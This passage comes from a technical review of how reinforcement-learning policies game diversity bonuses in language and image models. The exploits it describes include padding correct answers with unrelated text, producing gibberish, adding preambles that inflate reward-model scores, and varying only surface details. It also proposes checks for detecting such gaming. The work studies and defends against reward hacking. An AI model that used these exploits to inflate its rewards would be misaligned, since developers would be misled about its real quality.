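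The fix failed because answers can stay fairly close to the prompt and still spread out around it. Suppose four answers each have a similarity of 0.75 to the prompt but differ from it in different directions. Their similarity to one another is then only 0.56, and each earns 0.40 after the multiplication. Four copies of one answer earn 0.22 each, even if that answer's embedding matches the prompt's exactly.

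The padding stopped when the researchers replaced the check of the final answer with a reward model, which scores the quality of the whole response. They illustrate each exploit with a single response and don't report how common either was. They also list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because developers often train reasoning models on the correctness of the final answer alone.

### Whether the remaining variety was useful

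Because the padded answers were correct, pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten answers is right, is a better test than accuracy. Solving a problem in a different way can raise pass@10, unlike adding text after the final answer.

With the reward model in place, DQO raised pass@10 on GSM8K to 91.2%, from 87.9% for a policy trained on quality alone. Single-answer accuracy hardly changed, at 76.3% compared with 76.8%. When α was five times as high, pass@10 reached 93.3% and single-answer accuracy 77.7%. At least some of the added variety was therefore real.

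The encoder wasn't essential to this gain, since GRPO-entropy, which encourages randomness in the choice of tokens, reached 92.6% without one. Varied wording also didn't reliably indicate useful variety. GRPO-likelihood produced twice DQO's share of distinct four-word sequences, but its pass@10 was only 80.4%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the bonus on Dolly, a dataset of everyday instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They changed both α and the weight on the identity matrix I. The third column of the table below gives the most that one answer in a group of four can gain by being different, calculated from the formula. Distinct-1 is the number of unique words in ten answers divided by the total number of words, and quality is the reward model's average score.

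| α | Weight on I | Largest gain from being different | Distinct-1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 6.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 6.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 6.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 6.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.57 | 3.44 |

At α = 1, halving the weight on I increased the variety of words without lowering quality. Cutting it to 0.1 doubled distinct-1 from its original level, but quality fell by almost half. At that setting, an answer could gain about twice as much from being different as from being excellent. The average score of the best of ten answers also fell, from 8.74 to 6.38, so the extra variety didn't produce better options. Scoring the whole response with a reward model can't keep quality high if the diversity bonus outweighs that score.

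The quality scores in the table are comparable only with each other. In the paper's main comparison, the default setting scored 5.92 instead of 6.56, and the policy trained on quality alone scored 5.65.

The human study compared DQO, with the reward model, to policies trained on quality alone. Of its 18 prompts, three were for news summaries and five each for maths, instructions and short stories. Participants saw a set of answers from each policy, in random order, and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant no difference. DQO averaged 0.66, scoring above 0.5 on 17 prompts and exactly 0.5 on the other.

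People therefore fairly consistently saw somewhat more variety. However, the study is small, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many people took part. Participants judged only diversity, so differences with no value for the task could have raised DQO's score.

The researchers also used the study to check GPT-4o-mini, the language model they used to judge diversity automatically. Its average score for DQO was 0.67, almost the same as the human average. They describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 prompts is only about 0.41. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on which policy was more varied overall, but was much less reliable on how large the difference was for a given prompt.

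### An independent test on short stories

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DQO and compared DQO with two other methods. The first was a diversified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The diversified form gives more weight to answers whose embeddings lie far from the alternatives. The second was their own method, DivLM, which rewards variety in genre, tone, style and characters' names, all of which a language model identifies.

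DQO had little effect on the stories' diversity. The mean cosine distance between ten stories for the same prompt rose only from 0.125 to 0.135, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Human-written stories for the same prompts were 0.297 apart. DQO slightly increased the range of genres but reduced the range of tones. The stories improved, mainly because more of them had a proper ending.

Three people then rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. The table compares their average ratings, out of 5, with the embedding distances from the automatic test.

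| Method | Embedding distance | Human diversity rating | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| Diversified DPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Diversified DPO had the largest embedding distance, but people found its stories barely more varied than DQO's. Fewer than 2% of Diversified DPO's stories were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that raters may hesitate to call badly written stories diverse, so the low rating may partly reflect poor writing. The raters didn't see stories from the original model, so their scores don't show whether DQO improved on it.

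Another experiment tested embedding distance as a reward more directly. Two policies started from the same model, which already had extra training on fiction. Both received a reward for quality. One also received a reward for pairwise cosine distance, and the other for DivLM's four story attributes. In the table, a higher attribute score means the stories are spread more evenly over genres, tones or styles, or share fewer names.

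| Model | Embedding distance | Genre | Tone | Style | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.174 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Trained on distance | 0.230 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Trained on attributes | 0.226 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Training on distance raised the encoder's score by 32% and made the genres more varied, but variety in tone and style fell sharply. The policy could earn the distance reward with new subject matter while telling the stories in more similar ways. Training for quality may have contributed to the fall, but the policy trained on attributes had the same quality reward and became more varied in both respects. That policy also reached almost the same embedding distance without being rewarded for it.

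The attribute scores come from a language model that agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. These scores favour the policy trained on them, so the human ratings are better evidence that DivLM's stories were more varied. This bias doesn't affect the finding that variety in tone and style fell after training on embedding distance, because neither policy in that comparison was rewarded for those attributes.

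### Stories with different details and the same structure

Comments from GPT-4o-mini, the automatic judge in Chen and colleagues' paper, show a similar pattern. One task was to write a three- or four-sentence story containing certain keywords. According to the judge, most stories from the policy trained on quality alone began in much the same way, with an older woman pausing. DQO's stories had a range of names and professions, but many were about retired people reflecting on their past. The judge gave DQO 0.8 for diversity and the quality-only policy 0.4. Someone who wanted several story ideas might find DQO's set less varied than its score suggests.

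*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, looks for this kind of uniformity in how a story's mood develops (its emotional arc) and how the story begins (its opening type). Both features stayed uniform even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. They tentatively attribute this to hidden signals in the preference data that favour certain patterns, which the policy exploits and training then amplifies.

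If that diagnosis is right, the quality reward causes the uniformity and the diversity method fails to correct it. This differs from padding, where the policy exploits the diversity bonus itself. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which studies how post-training reduces variation in fiction, makes the related criticism that embedding distances don't identify which properties of a story are worth preserving.

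A sentence encoder may also barely register a story's opening or emotional arc, since the opening is a small part of a long story and the arc depends on order. The policy could then earn a larger bonus by changing names and settings than by varying either one.

### Arbitrary text and gibberish

Researchers at OpenAI encountered the padding problem earlier, in automated red teaming. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for writing test prompts whose embeddings differed from those of its earlier attempts. They found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to increase the measured diversity, although it made the prompts less meaningfully different.

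They added a length penalty and multiplied the separate rewards together, so that the policy had to score well on all of them at once. The penalty leaves the reward almost unchanged up to a length of 100, then lowers it to about half at 200, and doesn't increase after that. Padding can therefore still increase the total reward if it more than doubles the diversity factor, and the penalty doesn't discourage a policy already past 200 from writing even longer text.

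Beutel and colleagues also saw a diversity score mislead without padding. They reran an earlier method, Curiosity Red Teaming, with the same length penalty, and its prompts scored as varied on the metrics but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". This is their own reading of selected examples from a competing method, so it is weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

The original version of that method, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), had a safeguard against nonsense. The policy earned rewards for new wording, new sentence embeddings and randomness. When it had to write instructions that could plausibly come from a user, the researchers subtracted from its reward a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was gibberish. The classifier counted random characters, jumbled words and badly ungrammatical sentences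 as gibberish. With this penalty, most of the text was not gibberish.

The KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent gibberish by itself, because β was only 0.001. For a string of 20 unusual tokens, the penalty would be 18.4 at β = 0.1 but only 0.18 here. But Hong and colleagues also applied the gibberish term to policies without novelty rewards, and they don't report what happened without the term. Its inclusion is therefore evidence that they expected nonsense, but not that the embedding bonus caused it.

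*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did report nonsense output. The researchers had copies of a language model talk to one another for 200 rounds or more and tested 13 ways of keeping the conversations varied. One method used GRPO, with a KL-style penalty, to reward replies whose meaning differed from recent replies, from the start of the conversation and from what the other copies were writing.

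This was the only approach that significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. In the transcripts, the policy had degenerated into repetitive and often meaningless sequences. Each training run had its own sequence, so the conversations were far apart in embedding space even though none covered a range of ideas. Variety within each conversation did not reliably increase.

Part of this may be failed training rather than successful gaming. The part of the reward that compares a reply with recent ones should give little for repetition, although nonsense can still be far from the start of the conversation. The result is clearer evidence about evaluation than about gaming, because a researcher who saw only the distance between conversations would have counted the method as a success.

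### Why the known exploits are easy to see

Readers would notice most of these changes immediately, so they aren't adversarial in the strict sense. When a policy adds an unrelated problem to an answer, the embedding should move, because the text now covers another subject. The flaw is in the reward, which increases with any difference in content.

Earlier training also makes such exploits easier to find than precise adversarial strings. A model trained on collections of exercises probably sometimes starts another problem after finishing one, so reinforcement learning only has to make this behavior more frequent.

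Random text doesn't easily raise the diversity score. When Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the language model Phi-4 from 0 to 2, which makes its choice of tokens much more random, the vocabulary of its output grew about 36-fold, but the embedding distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. They embedded ten rounds of text at a time, so the effects of random words probably averaged out. Nonsense seems to raise the score only when each output contains a different kind of nonsense, as in the repetitive transcripts.

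Changes in layout are harder to classify. GPT-4o-mini scored DQO's answers on Dolly at 0.8 for diversity and those of the policy trained on quality alone at 0.4, partly because DQO's answers used more lists and other formatting. A policy might earn credit by presenting the same facts as a paragraph, a list and a set of headings. Readers would see the difference, and some might find it useful, but it would do little for someone who wanted different ideas.

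Subtler exploits may also have gone unnoticed. Researchers found padding and nonsense because both look strange. A policy that shifted the embeddings of its outputs through slightly unusual punctuation or word choice would not produce text that looks strange, and none of these studies tested for this.

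## Reward designs that guard a diversity bonus, and checks for gaming

Padding, blur and captions inside pictures all raised a reward without helping the user. Developers have responded by tying the diversity bonus to quality, and how they combine the two scores determines which bad outputs still get rewarded.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose output A is good and fairly unusual, output B is junk that resembles nothing else in its group, and output C is a correct answer followed by unrelated text. The quality judge checks only the final answer.

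| Output | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Padded correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Adding quality and diversity ranks B above A, while multiplying them ranks A above B, but both rankings depend on the numbers. If diversity had a weight below 0.9, addition would also rank A higher, and if B's quality were 0.45, multiplication would rank B higher. Under multiplication, doubling the diversity always makes up for halving the quality.

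Multiplying quality by diversity also requires quality scores that are never negative. Many reward models give negative scores, and −2 × 0.9 is lower than −2 × 0.1, so a policy would get a higher reward for repeating its bad answers than for varying them.

The padded answer gets the higher reward under both addition and multiplication. It would also pass a quality gate, which gives the bonus only to answers above some level of quality. These designs can stop padding only if the quality judge reads what the policy added. If a judge read the whole answer and lowered its quality score to 0.3, the padded answer would tie with A under addition and get a lower reward than A under multiplication, and a gate set at 0.5 would cancel its bonus.

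### A gate set by the original model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a training method for language models that uses a gate and three penalties. The policy answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". The reward for answer yᵢ is

rᵢ = λ_q · Q(yᵢ) + λ_d · g(yᵢ) · dᵢ + penalties

Here dᵢ is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers, measured with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that Chen and colleagues used. The gate g is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt:

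τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer that scores 3.1 then gets its whole diversity bonus, although the original model averages 4. The quality term Q discourages such answers somewhat, because it rises from zero at the threshold, but it levels off at a fixed maximum. If λ_d is large enough, the policy still gains by trading quality for diversity until its answers score just above the threshold. The policy of Shekhawat and colleagues could do the same with its CLIP threshold.

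The penalties cover excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting errors, including mentions of the role number. Each blocks an easy way to separate embeddings. Without the language penalty, the policy sometimes mixed languages to raise its reward, and quality fell.

The researchers also trained versions without the gate. Rewarding diversity alone gave the highest diversity scores, but the policy's accuracy on general tests collapsed when it answered in its numbered roles. With a plain weighted sum, a diversity weight of 1 gave a modest gain in diversity, while weights of 10 and 100 gave large gains but hurt accuracy.

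Some of MoDA's added variety is easy to verify without an encoder. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained policy gave 40. The wider results are mixed. The table compares the original model with the trained policy, both with and without hidden reasoning. The tasks are to give several distinct good answers (NoveltyBench), hypotheses that explain a dataset (HypoBench), and ideas for future papers (PreScience). Each test has its own quality score.

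| Test | Reasoning | Embedding distance, original | Embedding distance, MoDA | Quality, original | Quality, MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Off | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench | Off | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience | Off | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench | On | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench | On | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience | On | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

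With reasoning on, the cosine distances between six answers to the same question came close to 1 on NoveltyBench and HypoBench, which is the distance between unrelated texts. Answers to the same question should usually be more similar. On NoveltyBench, quality also fell by almost a third. Gaming would produce this pattern, but a policy that gave more unusual answers without gaming the bonus might produce it too.

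On a fourth set of prompts, Infinite-Chat, the distance reached 0.909. As its measure of quality there, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports accuracy on seven separate tests, which it ran on the policy without the numbered roles. That accuracy shows that the policy kept its general abilities, but it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers.

### Bonuses for correct answers only

Where an automatic check can tell right answers from wrong ones, correctness can serve as the gate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, do this for maths problems. Their method, DIVER, gives a correct answer the reward

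1 + λ · min(d, σ)

and a wrong answer 0. They set λ to 0.1 at first and lower it during training, and they cap the diversity d at σ = 0.65. The bonus is therefore never above 0.065.

DIVER measures diversity without an encoder. One version uses BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, and averages 1 − BLEU over the other answers in a group of eight. The other version extracts the formulas from each answer:

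d = (formulas that appear in no other answer) / (all formulas in the answer)

To test restricting the bonus to correct answers, Hu and colleagues also trained policies with the bonus applied to all answers and to wrong answers only. In both cases, answers became far longer and test scores dropped sharply, because longer answers scored higher on diversity. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

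The gate still lets padding through. Suppose a correct answer contains ten formulas, all of which appear in other answers. Adding an unrelated problem with ten new formulas raises d from 0 to 0.5, and adding 19 would reach the cap. Renaming the variables might work even better, since a program that compares formulas as strings would treat every renamed formula as new.

Keeping the bonus small gives less protection than it seems to, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When all eight answers are correct, only the bonus differs between them, so λ cancels out and the policy trains on diversity alone, at full strength. This may partly explain why changing λ had little effect on test scores.

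In another experiment, Hu and colleagues measured diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each answer. Answers were usually 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long, so this would have removed the reward for padding at the end, though the experiment wasn't designed to test padding. Measuring only the opening also lowered test scores, which suggests that useful differences often come late in a solution.

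At least part of DIVER's variety was useful. DIVER averaged 43.1% accuracy over six maths tests, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that loosens the clipping rule to encourage exploration. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved 70.5% of problems and the GRPO version solved 67.6%.

A higher diversity score did not by itself predict how many problems a model solved. The GRPO version gave more varied answers than DIVER on both of DIVER's measures and on two measures based on embeddings, yet it solved fewer problems. Hu and colleagues note that all four measures rank four training methods in the same order, and conclude that DIVER's two measures capture real differences in meaning. However, the comparison covers only four methods, and the one with the most varied answers was not the most useful.

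### Whether shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

DIVER includes a proof that its bonus cannot change which policy is best, and so does DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' method for image generators. If this were true, a policy could never gain in the long run by sacrificing quality for diversity.

The proofs use potential-based reward shaping, which goes back to a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Generation is treated as a series of states, such as a partly written answer or a partly denoised image. Each state s has a potential d(s), and every step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

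γ · d(s′) − d(s)

where γ discounts later rewards. When these rewards are added up over T steps, with the usual discounting, everything in the middle cancels:

γᵀ · d(final state) − d(starting state)

DIVER and DRIFT use the diversity of the output so far as the potential and set it to zero at the start. With γ = 1, the total shaping reward is then the diversity of the finished output. Both papers present this as an advantage, because the diversity of unfinished outputs never has to be measured. But it also makes the shaping reward equal to an ordinary additive bonus, which can change the best policy.

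The theorem avoids this by requiring the end state's potential to be zero in a task that ends. The total is then −d(starting state), which is the same for every output. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so such a bonus would disappear. A bonus therefore can't both satisfy the theorem and favour varied finished outputs.

The proofs are wrong at the final state of an output. They define an action's value under the new reward as its old value minus λ · d(s). No reward remains once an output is finished, so the value should then be zero under both rewards, but the definition gives −λ · d(final state). The proofs also treat d as a function of one output's state, whereas in practice the bonus depends on the other outputs in the group and changes as the policy changes.

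DIVER's settings provide a counterexample. Suppose a policy can either repeat one method that is always right or use a varied mix of methods that is right 95% of the time. Without the bonus, the single method scores higher. If its answers have no diversity and the mix gets the full bonus, the single method scores 1 and the mix scores 0.95 × 1.065, or 1.012. The mix scores higher as long as it is right more than 93.9% of the time. The small size of DIVER's bonus, not the theorem, limits the possible loss of accuracy.

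Both papers cap the bonus anyway and warn that a policy may over-exploit it. This caution is reasonable even if the theorem is correct, because the theorem would only describe the best policy, and training may stop at a different one. The experiment in which DIVER rewarded all answers shows how harmful an unguarded bonus can be.

### Clipping and selection in DRIFT

DRIFT measures an image's diversity as its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. Liu and colleagues cap this value because noisy pictures can earn exaggerated scores. They then calculate separate advantages for quality and diversity and add them:

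A = A_quality + λ · A_diversity

with λ at 0.5 or 0.6. Separate calculation keeps one reward from dominating because of its scale. It also gives diversity a fixed influence however little it varies within the group.

A low cap on the bonus made diversity fall quickly, because most images reached the cap and the bonus stopped distinguishing between them. Training was steadier with a cap of 1 than with a cap of 2, but the choice affected stability more than the final result. A cap limits the bonus that one strange image can receive, but any exploit that stays below the cap still increases the reward.

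The way DRIFT selects training images may protect it better against strange pictures. For each prompt, the policy generates twice as many images as it needs, and DRIFT trains on the half that lie closest together in DreamSim space. This selection is likely to discard an isolated blurry image before it receives any reward, but it may also discard a good image that is unusual.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liu and colleagues compared this selection with training on all 16 candidates. Selection discards the most scattered images, yet it raised DreamSim diversity, the diversity measure used in training, from 0.47 to 0.58. It also raised the normalised PickScore reward from 0.54 to 0.73.

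### Reweighting images that are already good

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, has no separate bonus. It calculates each image's advantage from the quality reward alone and then changes only the positive ones:

A′ = A · d if A > 0, and A′ = A otherwise

d is the image's cosine distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3. An image that scores below the group's average gains nothing from being unusual, so diversity can't turn a negative advantage positive. The design also has no weight to tune between the two scores.

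He and colleagues describe this as amplifying good images that are also varied, but in practice it mostly shrinks the advantages of good images that resemble others, because the distance between two pictures of the same subject is usually well below 1. An image with an advantage of 1 ends up with 0.05 if it has a near-duplicate at a distance of 0.05, and with 0.4 if its nearest neighbour is 0.4 away.

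"Good" here means above the group's average on the quality reward, so some images will still count as good even if the whole group gets worse. MoDA instead compares every answer with the original model. If the policy has learned to exploit the quality reward, the images that exploit it have positive advantages, and GARDO can reward them for being different.

GARDO's second safeguard compares an image's rank on the quality reward with its ranks on two other reward models, one for aesthetics and one for human preference. For example, if the quality reward scores legible lettering, and an image beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two, the image's suspicion score is 0.90 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.65. GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the images with the highest suspicion scores, starting with the top 10% and adjusting that share during training. It also often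 resets the reference model to the current policy. This lets the policy keep improving, but slow drift from the original model can add up without penalty.

The table shows what the diversity weighting added when He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5. They did not use the preference model HPSv3 in training.

| Task | Version | Task score | DINOv3 diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | 21.84 | 9.70 |
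| Legible lettering | GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| Legible lettering | Full GARDO | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |
| Requested objects (GenEval) | GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| Requested objects (GenEval) | Full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

HPSv3 rose together with diversity, so blurred or broken pictures are unlikely to explain the increase in diversity. But DINOv3 provided both the weighting and the diversity score, so we can't tell from these numbers how much variety people would see.

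The gain also depended on the training algorithm. With a different algorithm, DiffusionNFT, full GARDO scored 14.57 for diversity, compared with 13.87 for an ordinary KL penalty after the same number of steps. Both were far below the original model's 21.84.

### A learned judge of meaning

A developer can also replace the encoder's distances with a trained classifier that labels which answers in a group mean the same thing. DARLING, Li and colleagues' method of multiplying quality by diversity, uses such a classifier. An answer's diversity can then be the share of other answers that differ from it in meaning. Rewording an answer doesn't raise this score if the classifier labels both versions as equivalent, and moving two answers further apart adds nothing once they count as different.

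Such a score rewards disagreement even when a question has only one right answer. Suppose seven of eight answers give Einstein's correct birthday and one gives a wrong date. Each correct answer differs from one of the other seven, so its diversity is 0.14, while the wrong answer has a diversity of 1. If the quality judge gives each correct answer 1.0 and the wrong one 0.2, multiplying quality by diversity gives each correct answer 0.14 and the wrong one 0.20, so the wrong answer scores higher. A strict check that gave the wrong answer a quality of zero would prevent this. MoDA lets users avoid the problem after training by leaving out the role instruction when they want a single answer.

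A judge that scores differences in meaning can also reward differences that have no value. *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained DARLING on the paper's own data and tested it on PreScience. The embedding distance between DARLING's proposed papers rose from 0.155 to 0.541. Their variety also rose from 0.431 to 0.559 as scored by a separate classifier, trained to detect whether one text follows from another, but their quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

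When DARLING was trained on data like that used in its own recipe, distance rose only to 0.192 and quality fell only to 4.03. The larger collapse may therefore reflect poor training rather than a policy that learned to fool its judge. A competing team also reported that collapse, but it still shows that two quite different diversity measures can rise together while the outputs get much worse.

### Whether quality judges can be gamed

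Every design that relies on a learned quality judge can still be gamed through that judge. MoDA's reward model tends to favour long answers, and when the researchers used it to train another language model, GLM-4-9B, the policy began its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...". The policy's quality score on NoveltyBench was about 2.7, down from 4.14 for the original model. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.3, so they account for around 40% of the loss.

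MoDA already had a length penalty, but it was the same for every prompt. A preamble that adds little to the length of an essay can be longer than the whole answer to a question that asks for one word. MoDA's gate for the diversity bonus uses the same reward model, so a preamble that raises an answer's score can help the answer qualify.

Judges of images have the same weakness, as the captions in T-DIG's pictures showed. Adding a second judge helped T-DIG, and GARDO uses the same idea when it compares three reward models. This works only while the judges have different faults. If all of them favour long answers or heavy detail, they will all give the exploit a high score.

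Robust encoders and encoders that keep learning during training make the distances themselves harder to manipulate, but they don't help with padding.

### How to check a trained policy

Since each design leaves some exploits open, developers need to check the results as well as the reward. Four checks cover different failures:

1. **Compare encoders.** Measure how much diversity increased on the training encoder and on held-out encoders of a different kind. For images, one check could use raw colours at low resolution. For text, it could count distinct answers or solution methods.
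2. **Ask people.** Run blind comparisons of sets, and ask both which set is more varied and which people would rather choose from. Include sets from the original model and from a model that was simply asked for variety.
3. **Inspect the highest-scoring outputs.** Sort outputs by their diversity bonus and read or view the top ones. Remove anything suspicious, such as text after the final answer or a border, and calculate the bonus again.
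4. **Repeat all three during training.** Use several checkpoints and new prompts each time.

The comparison between encoders needs a control, because scores on different encoders rarely rise by the same proportion, even without gaming. Liu and colleagues provide one by testing DRIFT, which optimised DreamSim distance, and GARDO, which did not, on the same generators. The next table shows how much of the diversity removed by plain GRPO each method recovered.

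| Generator and quality reward | DRIFT: DreamSim | DRIFT: CLIP | DRIFT: Vendi | GARDO: DreamSim | GARDO: CLIP | GARDO: Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 52% | 20% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 46% | 21% | 13% | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 34% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv2 | 23% | 24% | 13% | 9% | 6% | −5% |

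Comparing DreamSim with the Vendi score suggests that part of DRIFT's gain was specific to DreamSim, its training encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between the two measures was clearly wider for DRIFT than for GARDO with both quality rewards. The gap in DRIFT's first row is weaker evidence. There, DRIFT recovered half of the lost diversity on DreamSim and only a fifth on the other measures, but GARDO also recovered twice as much on DreamSim as on CLIP, so most of that gap comes from the measures themselves.

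Even this comparison is imperfect. DreamSim contains a version of CLIP, so the CLIP score is not fully independent, and DRIFT and GARDO differ in much more than their encoders. A cleaner control would be a second DRIFT policy trained with the same settings but a different encoder.

Human comparisons need enough votes to detect a moderate effect. If raters prefer the new policy in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Several votes on the same pair of sets add less information than votes on different pairs, because they depend on the same few outputs.

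Sorting outputs by bonus helps find exploits, which can be rare and still receive much of the reward. If one output in 200 contains an exploit, a random sample of 50 will contain no exploits 78% of the time. If the exploit earns an unusually large bonus, it will be near the top of a sorted list. The removal test then measures its effect, much as deleting GLM-4-9B's preambles showed how much they had lowered quality.

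A single early check can miss problems that appear only after long training, as they did with Gao and colleagues' generator and T-DIG's policy. Repeated checks become less reliable once developers use a held-out encoder to choose settings or checkpoints, because they are then indirectly optimising for its scores. They should reserve one encoder and one group of human raters solely for a final test.
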